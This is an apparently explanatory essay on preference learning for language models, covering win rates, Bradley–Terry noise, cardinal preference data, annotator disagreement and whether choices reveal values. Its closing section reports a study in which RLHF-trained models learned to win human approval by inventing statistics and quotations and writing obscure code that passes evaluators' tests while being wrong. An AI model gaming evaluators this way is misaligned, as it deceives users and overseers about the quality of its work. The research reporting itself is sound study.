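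The routing model is also a simplification. Zhao and colleagues support it with findings that reasoning behaviour is already present in models before preference training and that reinforcement learning on a single example can work well. But they acknowledge a lively debate about what this training does. Nobody can count the capabilities in a real network, so the theorem doesn't predict the loss for any particular model. The more general point needs much weaker assumptions. A model that can't give every prompt its best response has to compromise, and ordinal labels don't show which compromises are worthwhile.

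### Backtracking as a compromise

Zhao and colleagues suggest that backtracking, in which a model stops to check or revise its reasoning, may be a compromise like T. It lengthens answers that were right on the first attempt, but it corrects some that would otherwise be wrong. Suppose a direct style answers 70% of prompts correctly, and a backtracking style answers those and another 20%. If the evaluator prefers the shorter response whenever both are correct, the direct style wins at least 70% of comparisons despite being correct less often.

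One test of whether judges prefer direct answers to answers with backtracking used questions from two benchmarks, MATH and LiveBench, and paired two correct answers to each question, one of each kind. The judge, another language model called Gemini 2.0 Pro, preferred the direct answer by 78% to 22% on MATH and by 52% to 41% on LiveBench when given standard instructions for annotators. When the instructions asked only which response was better, the margins grew to 94% to 6% and 70% to 30%. The direct answers were the shortest available and the backtracking answers the longest, but the preference persisted when both were as short as possible.

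The experiment uses only correct answers, so it leaves out the prompts on which backtracking helps most. In the example with accuracies of 70% and 90%, the direct style would still win more often overall with the MATH figures (about 55% to 35%), but backtracking would win more often with the LiveBench figures (about 49% to 36%). Whether preference training discourages backtracking therefore depends on how strongly judges dislike it and how often it corrects an answer that would otherwise be wrong.

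### Whether choice frequencies reveal strength

Both theorems so far assume noiseless labels. Real annotators sometimes choose the worse response, and under the Bradley–Terry model they do so less often when the difference in scores is larger. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the choice probabilities then encode the strength of preference. A difference of 0.2 gives a preference probability of 0.55 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88, so with enough labels a developer could recover both differences. The arbitrary constant in the scores for each prompt doesn't affect the ranking of models. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that when preferences come from a known model of this kind, existing algorithms for learning from rewards can learn from comparisons with little or no loss of efficiency.

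Whitfill and Slocum reply that when almost everyone makes the same choice, the frequency of that choice doesn't show how much is at stake. Almost everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and almost everyone prefers accurate health advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model would treat these as equally large improvements. Choice frequencies also partly measure how easy a difference is to see, so a subtle but dangerous medical error might produce a less decisive vote than the spelling mistake.

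Large differences would be hard to measure even if the Bradley–Terry model were right. Annotators would choose the worse response about once in 22,000 comparisons for a difference of 10, and about once in 485 million for a difference of 20. A developer could instead measure a difference of 20 using a chain of responses of intermediate quality, with five steps of 4 that each have a measurable probability of 0.982. But most preference datasets have a single label for each pair. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that a model fitted to those labels without any restriction would push every difference towards infinity. Reward models avoid this by generalising from similar responses, so their estimates of strength are indirect.

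The developer must also know how utility differences translate into choice probabilities. The function that maps one to the other is called the link function, and in the usual Bradley–Terry model it is the logistic function. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) presents a training method for cases where the link function is unknown. The method estimates only which of two options is better, not by how much.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem with Bradley–Terry noise. They assume that

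P(*y* over *y′*) = utility(*y*) / (utility(*y*) + utility(*y′*)),

and the loss can then reach a factor of order *m*, which is worse than without noise. The bound is larger because this theorem lets some prompts have much higher utilities than others. Utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a preference probability of 0.9, and so do utilities of 0.009 and 0.001, so the probabilities reveal only ratios within each prompt.

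This doesn't refute the positive results, which assume that utility is the Bradley–Terry score. The new theorem assumes that utility is the Bradley–Terry strength, whose logarithm is the score. Both assumptions fit any set of Bradley–Terry probabilities equally well, so no amount of choice data could show which is right, but they can rank models differently. In the three-response example, *a*, *b* and *c* have scores of 2.603, 0.405 and 0, and strengths of 13.5, 1.5 and 1. Compare a model that always produces *b* with one that produces *a* 10% of the time and *c* 90% of the time. The first model has the higher expected utility if utility is the score (0.405 to 0.260), but the second does if utility is the strength (2.25 to 1.5).

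The counter-argument therefore works only with an extra assumption about what the noise means. Using a single *h* for every prompt in a win rate involves a similar assumption, that equally decisive preferences are equally important.

### Asking for strength directly

A developer can also ask annotators how strong their preferences are. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* points out that binary labels discard ties and judgements such as "slightly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded labels and reports results that match or beat those of earlier methods that set the size of each grade by hand. Grades give more information than binary labels, but they don't fix a common scale. Whitfill and Slocum note that a rating of 5 out of 5 isn't meaningfully five times as good as a rating of 1.

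Kaufmann and colleagues compared several signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair. They trained reward models to give larger score differences to stronger preferences and tested them on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. Using annotators' labels of "slight" or "clear" raised accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.414). Using agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points. This result gives some support to choice frequencies as a useful signal, although the benchmark tests only which response a model ranks higher and can't show whether the model weighs prompts correctly.

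Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five paid annotators to state the most they would pay to get the better of two responses rather than the worse one. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's dataset, and the resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, has over 25,000 judgements. The annotators reported informally that stating an amount made each comparison take roughly 6–10% longer. In one example with a high value (6.34), the worse response to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error message. In one with a low value (0.13), both responses explained the term "nuclear family" and differed mainly in tone and detail.

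They then changed the DPO loss to use these amounts. If *w* is the amount the annotator would pay to get *y* instead of *y′*, the new loss is

( β × ln( model(*y*) / start(*y*) ) − β × ln( model(*y′*) / start(*y′*) ) − *w* )².

Ordinary DPO widens the gap between the two implicit rewards without a target size, while this method, CDPO, trains the gap to equal *w*. On held-out pairs, the mean squared error in predicting the stated amounts was 55.92% lower with CDPO than with DPO. Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence that the amounts contain more than noise. The comparison rather favours CDPO, though, because CDPO is trained on the same error measure as the test and DPO isn't. CDPO could have a lower error just by getting the typical size of the gaps right.

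They also argue against Bradley–Terry on the grounds that the stated amounts don't follow a logistic distribution. This argument is weak because the model specifies how often an annotator would choose each response in a given pair but doesn't restrict how differences in quality vary from one pair to another.

### Results after training

The most direct experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could judge the models as wholes. DPO and CDPO each weighted the two models using labels on the individual prompts. CDPO gave more weight to a model the annotator preferred, or liked equally, in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO did so in 91.7% and DPO in 33.3%. This supports the main claim that strength of preference on individual prompts helps predict preferences between models. However,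 Whitfill and Slocum tried several designs in a pilot and expanded the one with promising results, which makes it more likely that CDPO's advantage arose by chance.

In a second experiment, a reward model supplied the preference strengths and also scored the trained models. CDPO achieved a 50% higher average reward than DPO and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. The advantage was greatest on pairs with large differences in reward. But the strengths were exact by construction, so the experiment doesn't show how well CDPO works with cardinal labels from people.

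The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the human judgements.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with annotators on held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

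CDPO did better where the stakes were higher and worse on style, as the theory predicts. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, classified each pair as differing in substance or style. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, CDPO's win rate was about 55% higher than DPO's, but DPO's was so low that the gain was only 2.1 percentage points.

These results are much less convincing than those of the first experiment. Both methods agreed with the annotators at about the rate expected by chance, and Whitfill and Slocum don't report margins of error. The figures also vary a lot with β. With β = 0.01, unweighted agreement was 50.0% for DPO and 65.0% for CDPO, while with β = 0.25 it was 34.0% for both, well below chance. CDPO did at least as well as DPO at every setting, so it may have a real benefit, but the size of that benefit is very uncertain.

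### Whether money measures value

Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough judgements of willingness to pay, training can always select the best available model. The proof assumes that utility is quasi-linear in money, meaning an extra dollar is worth the same to the evaluator however much they have already spent. An improvement worth $5 is then as good as five improvements worth $1 each. The assumption is reasonable for small amounts but less so for the medical error, because a person's savings limit what they can pay to avoid serious harm but don't limit how bad the harm would be.

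The annotators also never paid the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite a review of experiments in which stated and actual payments were not very different, but those experiments covered other goods. An annotator who earns about $15 an hour and won't follow the medical advice has to imagine what a correct answer would be worth to someone who will follow it. The developer's priorities may differ from those of both the annotator and that person. In a small check, annotators agreed with one another only about 67% of the time, and only one annotator gave an amount for each training example.

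For some judgements, annotators rated improvements relative to a reference improvement with a value of 1 instead of using money, and the dataset mixes both kinds. Whitfill and Slocum also divided each annotator's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts to put them on a similar scale. With one annotator, this doesn't change the ranking of models, because every value is divided by the same number. When several annotators label different prompts, the scaling makes their preferences count as equally strong on average, even if one of them happened to see more serious prompts than the others.

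Stated amounts can be useful even if they are imprecise. In the medical example, A is the better model as long as the correction is worth more than 0.4, so an estimate of 10 instead of 100 would lead to the same choice. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting theory result that the number of cardinal judgements needed to keep the loss within a constant factor grows only with the square of log *m*. They suggest that annotators could flag especially bad responses or state the size of some preferences, while most labels remain ordinary comparisons.

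## Disagreement between annotators

Annotators may split evenly between two responses for at least three reasons. Everyone may be nearly indifferent and choose differently from one occasion to the next. Half may firmly prefer one response and half the other. Or they may all have wanted to abstain but been required to choose. The preference probability is 0.5 in every case, so no *h*-win rate can distinguish them. But a developer might want to treat indifference as noise, offer opposed groups different models, and rewrite a question that people would rather not answer.

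### What anonymous labels leave open

*What Does Disagreement Mean?*, a 2026 workshop paper by Saravanan, Salla and Kota, works out exactly how much remains unknown. It assumes that an annotator's true answer to a comparison is +1 for the first response, −1 for the second, or 0 for anything else, such as a tie or a refusal. Each annotator has a lean, which is the average answer they would give if asked many times. Three quantities then describe the population:

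- the aggregate direction μ, which is the average lean
- the persistent disagreement τ, which is the variance of the lean between annotators
- the non-binary mass α, which is the average probability of answering 0.

Suppose that the form forces a choice, and that annotators who would have answered 0 pick either response with equal probability. The preference probability is then (1 + μ) / 2, so anonymous labels identify μ. The paper proves that they reveal nothing else about τ and α beyond two limits:

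α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

Every combination within these limits fits the data equally well. In the running example, annotators prefer *b* to *c* with probability 0.6, so μ is 0.2. Three very different populations would give that result.

| Population | μ | τ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every annotator picks *b* 60% of the time | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% always pick *b* and 40% always pick *c* | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0 |
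| 20% always pick *b* and 80% would rather abstain | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

More labels of the same kind don't help tell these populations apart. Any test between two of them will be wrong at least half the time for one of the two. Only a unanimous result determines τ and α, because both must then be zero.

The assumption that undecided annotators choose evenly is optimistic. If they tend to pick the longer response instead, the labels record this habit as a preference, and even μ is misleading.

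### Repeated labels and abstention

A developer can measure persistent disagreement by asking some annotators the same question twice. If *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are one annotator's two labels, coded as +1 or −1, then

τ = average of *Y*₁ × *Y*₂ − μ².

The proof treats an annotator's two labels as independent draws with the same lean. The average of their product is therefore the square of the lean, and the average squared lean minus the squared average is the variance. An equivalent formula uses rates of disagreement:

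τ = 2 × (disagreement between two annotators − disagreement of one annotator with themselves).

For example, suppose 62.5% of annotators pick *b* nine times in ten and the other 37.5% pick *c* nine times in ten. The preference probability is again 0.6. Two different annotators disagree 48% of the time, but one annotator asked twice gives different answers 18% of the time, so τ is 2 × (0.48 − 0.18) = 0.60. If every annotator picked *b* 60% of the time, both rates would be 48% and τ would be zero.

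Developers usually report how often annotators agree with one another but not how often they contradict themselves, and this formula requires both. InstructGPT's annotators, for example, disagreed with one another 27.4% of the time. None of that disagreement was persistent if they contradicted themselves just as often, while τ averaged about 0.55 if they never did.

Adding an abstention option identifies α and μ but not τ, so a developer who wants all three also needs repeated labels. These labels have to be independent, because an annotator who remembers their first answer may repeat it, which makes disagreement look more persistent than it is. Persistent disagreement also does not necessarily reflect different values, since two annotators may consistently interpret the instructions differently.

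A developer may need a lot of data to tell whether τ and α for one comparison are above given thresholds. If each is at least 0.1 from its threshold, the paper's guarantee for 95% confidence requires about 61,300 ordinary labels, 15,300 repeated pairs and 960 labels with an abstention option. Far fewer were enough in its simulations, which used 512 ordinary labels per comparison and at most 64 of each other kind. Combining all three kinds reliably distinguished comparisons that called for averaging, personalisation or a further question, while ordinary labels alone did little better than guessing. But all the data were synthetic and came from the same constructions as the proofs, so the simulations check the mathematics and don't show whether real annotators behave as the model assumes.

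### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, their mood, and the instructions they received.

Their main illustration is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which helps the majority slightly and hurts low-income students a great deal. To put numbers on this, suppose that mentioning the grant costs each of the 80% who don't need it 1 unit of utility and gives the other 20% a benefit of 20 units. The average effect is

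0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2,

but only 20% of users prefer the response that mentions the grant. This is like the earlier case of one medical correction against two improvements in style, except that the trade-off is between people instead of prompts.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context and uniformly random comparison pairs, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their average preference probability against the others. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give the corresponding result for DPO's implicit reward when the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from any fixed distribution. This follows because, at the best fit, the model's average predicted preference probability for each response equals the true average. The prediction increases with the response's score, so the scores and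 the true averages have the same order.

Without a KL penalty, RLHF selects the response with the highest plain win rate against the distribution that supplied the data, even when no set of scores fits the preferences. The choice of comparison distribution doesn't affect the optimum when Bradley–Terry holds, but the pooled preferences of people who each follow Bradley–Terry generally don't follow it. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, half the users give three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward, at 5. If the first two responses are equally common, the second also has the highest win rate when the third makes up 2% of the data. When the third makes up 4%, the first has the highest win rate, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

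With rewards estimated from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, changing how often each answer appeared as an opponent could also change the ranking by win rate for 306 questions, and the top answer for 136 of those.

If hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response, the reward model still ranks responses by average utility, under mild conditions. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover that ranking in general from comparisons alone.

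They also tried to detect the problem by having the reward model estimate a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single score. They used Anthropic's dataset, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. For pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. One version of their model, which scored each response near the bottom of its estimated distribution, did so 13.4% of the time, though its accuracy on helpfulness was slightly lower (66.2% compared with 68.2%). The estimated spread can flag responses that deserve a closer look, but it doesn't distinguish lasting disagreement from momentary noise.

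### Recovering distinct groups

A developer who wants to serve opposed groups separately must first identify them. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that this is impossible in general when each user gives one label on one pair, even with infinitely many users. If half the users have exactly the opposite rewards to the other half, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone were indifferent.

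Asking each user to choose the best of three responses can solve this. For example, half the users might give a long, a medium and a short response rewards of 2, 0 and −2, while the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. If each user chooses a response with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, 44.1% choose the long response, 11.7% the medium one and 44.1% the short one. Indifferent users would choose each a third of the time. The medium response's low share shows that users are divided, which could not be detected by comparing any two of the responses.

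The general theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues restate from a 2012 econometrics paper by Fox and others, recovers the whole distribution of preferences from one such choice per user. It assumes that:

- each user's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response
- the responses vary enough in those features
- the distribution of weights doesn't have extremely heavy tails
- the choice of what to show a user doesn't depend on their preferences.

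Ordinary pairs are also enough if each user compares many different ones. Each user has to compare at least as many distinct pairs as there are features, and the method needs the user's preference probability for each pair, not just a single label. A realistic reward model has thousands of features, so this would require far more comparisons than anyone would make.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice between short phrases. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, alternates between estimating which group each user belongs to and training a separate model for each group. The table gives accuracy on each group's preferences, using whichever model suits that group best.

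| Training | Group 1 (30% of users) | Group 2, the opposite (30%) | Group 3 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, one model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with known groups | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Choices among three options helped with the opposed groups, as the theory predicts, but the models still did much worse than models trained with known groups. Some of the improvement may not come from identification, because a choice among three also carries more information than a choice between two.

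### Learning the average across groups

Shirali and colleagues instead want to train a single model for everyone, with the highest average reward across types of user. Anonymous comparisons aren't enough for this either.

In one of their examples, three equally common types of reader judge summaries of different lengths.

| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
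| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward. But if each type follows Bradley–Terry, readers choose it over either the long or the short summary with probability 0.503. Type A's strong preference for long summaries counts for little more than the mild preferences of types B and C, because a choice probability can't exceed 1.

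DPO makes this mistake because it models the population as a single person. The long summary's average advantage over the medium one is 0.333, and one person with that advantage would choose the long summary with probability 0.583. The observed probability is 0.497, so DPO ranks the medium summary higher. Shirali and colleagues correct the prediction using the variance of the advantage between types, which is 3.56 here. The corrected prediction is 0.511, much closer to the observed value.

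The usual kinds of estimator can't identify this variance from anonymous labels, but they can if the developer knows when two labels came from the same person. The same sort of link between labels identifies τ. The result is only approximate, and the approximation is worse when people differ a great deal.

With a label from every type on every pair, a developer can learn the best model exactly. The method keeps only pairs on which all types agree. In the example, all three types choose the long summary with probability

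0.953 × 0.269 × 0.269 ≈ 0.069,

and all three choose the medium one with probability 0.025. The ratio is 2.718, whose logarithm is 1, the sum of the three types' advantages. Dividing by three gives the correct average of 0.333.

However, the types agree only 9.4% of the time here, so the method discards over 90% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, no DPO-like loss can avoid this waste if it depends on the responses only through their probabilities under the trained and starting models. A developer can avoid it by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores, but this requires more training and storage.

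They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on data from three simulated types with different preferences about length. Training on unanimous labels raised the DPO model's agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. To get those labels, they sampled simulated choices repeatedly until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

### Distortion across people

The summary example raises the question of how much average utility a method can lose. *Distortion of AI Alignment*, by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, measures this loss by distortion. Distortion here is the best attainable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, assuming unlimited comparisons and the worst possible population of users.

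The paper considers one prompt at a time and assumes that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1. Each user follows their own Bradley–Terry model and chooses *y* over *y′* with probability

σ( γ × (utility(*y*) − utility(*y′*)) ),

where σ is the logistic function and γ sets how consistently people choose the better response. If they choose a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99% of comparisons, γ is about 4.6. In the main model, the two responses in each pair are independent draws from a fixed distribution that includes every response.

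Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose that 18.7% of users value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining 81.3% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. With γ at 4.6, every pair splits 50–50. The special response has an average utility of 0.187 and the others have 0.081, but if each user labels only one pair, the data contain no clue about which response is special. With many responses, any method will almost certainly miss it and lose a factor of about 2.3. In general, the unavoidable factor is

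*D* = (γ / 2) × (1 + e^−γ) / (1 − e^−γ),

which is 2.34 for γ = 4.6 and close to γ / 2 when γ is large. It doesn't grow with the number of responses. The factor of √*m* in the earlier theorem about capabilities came from labels with no noise, whereas noisy choices carry some information about strength.

The bounds for particular methods are as follows, where a KL limit restricts how far the model can move from the starting model.

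| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | *D* | *D* |
| RLHF and DPO | More than *D* and at most *D*²; at least about γ when γ is large | Can grow exponentially with γ |

Nash learning therefore achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per user. At γ = 4.6, it always delivers at least 43% of the best attainable average utility. The result also holds for training with a KL penalty, if the trained model is compared only with models no further from the starting model. RLHF without a KL limit has a distortion between 2.34 and 5.50 for the same γ. With a KL limit, its distortion has no upper bound if the data collector doesn't draw the two responses in a pair independently.

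An example based on the paper's proof shows why a KL limit can hurt RLHF. The example has three responses, G, H and K, and γ is 4.6.

| Users | G | H | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (96%) | 0.218 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority (4%) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.209 | 0.040 | 0.960 |

Suppose K makes up 99% of the responses in the data, with G and H equally rare. The scores of G and H then depend mostly on how often users choose each over K. Users choose H over K 4.9% of the time and G over K 4.6%, so the reward model ranks H above G. This would do no harm if the trained model could produce K. But if the starting model produces only G and H, each half the time, RLHF can only shift probability between those two. With a KL limit of ln 2, the trained model produces only H, whose average utility is less than a fifth of G's. With γ at 10 and an even smaller minority, the loss can exceed a factor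 of 600.

Nash learning compares G and H directly and chooses G, because users prefer G 70% of the time. G also has the higher win rate against the starting model, 0.601 to 0.399. RLHF fails here because its data come from a very different distribution from the starting model's. The paper leaves open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the two distributions are the same.

### Win rate as a measure of collective welfare

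The proof for Nash learning also shows what a win rate implies about average utility. The logistic function is curved, but one can bound it between straight lines, and under the paper's assumptions this gives

win rate − 0.5 ≤ γ × ( model's average utility − opponent's average utility / *D* ) / 4.

A model with a win rate of at least 0.5 against an opponent therefore achieves at least 1/*D* of that opponent's average utility. Nash learning produces a model with a win rate of at least 0.5 against every permitted opponent, including the best attainable model, so it guarantees at least 1/*D* of the best attainable average utility.

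The same guarantee is weak for an ordinary comparison with the starting model. In the example with the special response, suppose the minority shrinks from 18.7% to 18% and the starting model always gives the special response. A model that always gives one of the other responses then has a win rate of 0.504, a slight improvement, but average utility falls by more than half, from 0.180 to 0.082.

Choosing a different *h* can't fix this, because a preference probability averages over people before *h* transforms it. Readers prefer the medium summary to the long one with probability 0.503, so every strictly increasing *h* gives the medium summary the better score in that comparison. If the developer knew each reader's type, they could calculate the logit win rate within each type and then average. The result would correctly favour the long summary by 0.333, but calculating it requires more than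 the pooled preference probabilities that the win-rate theorem takes as given.

Average utility is also a contestable measure of welfare. It assumes that utility can be compared between people, and it can favour a response that a few people love and most mildly dislike. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a developer who shares that worry might consider it an advantage that win rate is insensitive to extremes. In the Pell Grant case, however, the students who most need useful information lose it because of this insensitivity.

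## Whether choices reveal values

People can firmly and consistently choose something that is bad by their own standards. A developer who knew exactly how strongly each person prefers one response to another, and exactly how people disagree, could therefore predict everyone's choices but might not know whether those choices are good by each person's own standards.

Economists have worried for decades about inferring values from choices. Lambert mentions two classic objections in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies his textbook. Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that choice and preference are different things, and Albert Hirschman argued in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy flattery and wish they didn't.

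### From a choice to a value

A tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord can keep her deposit. One response assures her that he can't and cites a law. The other explains that it depends on her contract and the state of the flat. She picks the first. To conclude that the first response serves her values better, one has to assume that:

- she is informed, so she knows whether the law exists and applies to her
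- she is competent to follow both responses and spot a mistake in the time she has
- nobody has manipulated her, for example with flattery or invented evidence
- she is judging what matters to her, and not guessing what someone else would want.

If the law doesn't exist, measuring her preference more carefully won't help. She would make the same choice if asked again, would have no reason to abstain, and might pay a lot for the false reassurance.

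The last assumption is doubtful for paid annotators, because they usually aren't the people who will use the answer. Lambert lists as open questions whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values, and whether the labels they give at work carry over to users.

### Preferences and errors in the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a developer can't learn what mistakes people make, and then correct for them, from behaviour alone. In their model, a person has a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, but knows it perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that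 haven't come up.

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour. For example, a person who always picks the longer of two answers could have a reward function that favours long answers, short answers or neither.

| How the person chooses | Value of the longer answer | Value of the shorter answer | Choice |
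|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better answer | 1 | 0 | Longer |
| Picks the worse answer | −1 | 0 | Longer |
| Picks the longer answer whatever its value | 0 | 0 | Longer |

The three explanations predict the same choice in every comparison, so further comparisons can't show which one is right. A developer who trains a chatbot to write longer answers would help this person if the first explanation is right, harm them if the second is, and waste their time if the third is.

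When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often favour the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Running a planner and reward function that fit the data produces the person's behaviour. A few more lines of code can turn that behaviour into a planner that ignores values, or a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. These empty explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one that fits.

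Putting a minus sign on both the planner and the reward function turns a sensible explanation of someone's choices into one where the person wants the reverse and fails every time. The two explanations are almost the same length.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the empty ones, because it has to specify the form and extent of each bias. Their formal results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which any chosen explanation is very short. But the argument from minus signs requires very few assumptions about the language.

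The same ambiguity affects Bradley–Terry scores. In the running example, annotators prefer *b* to *c* with probability 0.6, a logit of 0.405. If *b* is also the longer response, it could be better by 0.405, with length having no effect on the choice, or worse by 0.595, with its length adding 1.0 to the logit.

A developer could test this by showing people a longer and a shorter version of the same content. If people chose the longer version 73% of the time, length would add 1.0. However, the test wouldn't show whether preferring the longer version is a mistake. Some people may find a slower explanation easier to follow, and for them the extra length is part of what makes the response good.

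### Replies to the ambiguity

One objection is that people regularly distinguish what others want from the mistakes they make, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They suggest building a minimal set of these "normative assumptions" into AI systems.

They also cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Most people would call this an error, because the number has nothing to do with the goods. The behaviour alone doesn't show that it is an error, but the assumption needed to call it one is hardly controversial. The theorem is therefore compatible with knowing a good deal about what people want, provided the observer adds some assumption to the data.

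*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general assumption, resource rationality, which holds that many apparent errors are sensible uses of limited time, attention and computing power. For example, a person may act out of habit because making a new plan would take too long. The assumption makes the backwards chooser in the table implausible, since always picking the worse answer takes as much thought as always picking the better one. It also gives more weight to decisions that people thought about for longer.

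Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered this idea. They thought it would be extremely difficult to apply and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. That objection is strong against a theory that explains biases by the environments in which humans evolved, but weaker against the modest claim that an annotator with three minutes takes shortcuts. Even so, resource rationality doesn't settle the example about length, because picking the longer answer could be a quick rule of thumb for quality or a real taste for detail.

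Another reply is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat her only with one particular pair of tens. Bob plays confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. She calls in both cases, but an observer who could see whether she was reasoning from the cards or from Bob's manner would know what she wanted.

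This only works if the observer knows what each step in her thinking stands for, which is hard to work out for a human brain. In practice, one could watch Alice play a hand where she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree this would help, but say it does so because people already make a huge number of assumptions about other people.

### Approval without accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the gap between choices and quality grows when a model trains on human approval. It used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program that counted as correct only if it passed all of a problem's tests (34 on average).

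The models had 7 billion parameters and were trained using PPO. Two reward models were tried for reading, one based on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so the reward was whether the program passed the two simplest tests. This imitated a human evaluator well, since its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two humans. The correlation between human verdicts and actual correctness was only 0.49.

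The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes and could run the code. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. Each task used 250 questions.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
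|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' accuracy barely changed. With the first reward model, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in the difficulty of the questions it missed can't explain the increase.

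These evaluators judged one output at a time, but their verdicts imply a win rate. Suppose an evaluator prefers a program they think is correct to one they think is wrong, and otherwise picks at random. The win rate of the model after RLHF against the model before it is then 0.5 plus half the difference in approval. For programming problems that both got wrong, this gives

0.5 + (0.479 − 0.296) / 2 ≈ 0.59.

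The RLHF model would win 59% of these comparisons without solving any problems. A side-by-side comparison might make some errors easier to notice, so the real figure could be lower.

After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing statistics and quotations, and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests, and some incorrect programs passed all of them. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier program failed the evaluator's tests despite passing 58.3% of the full set. Training made approved outputs more likely, which could produce these results without the model intending to mislead anyone.

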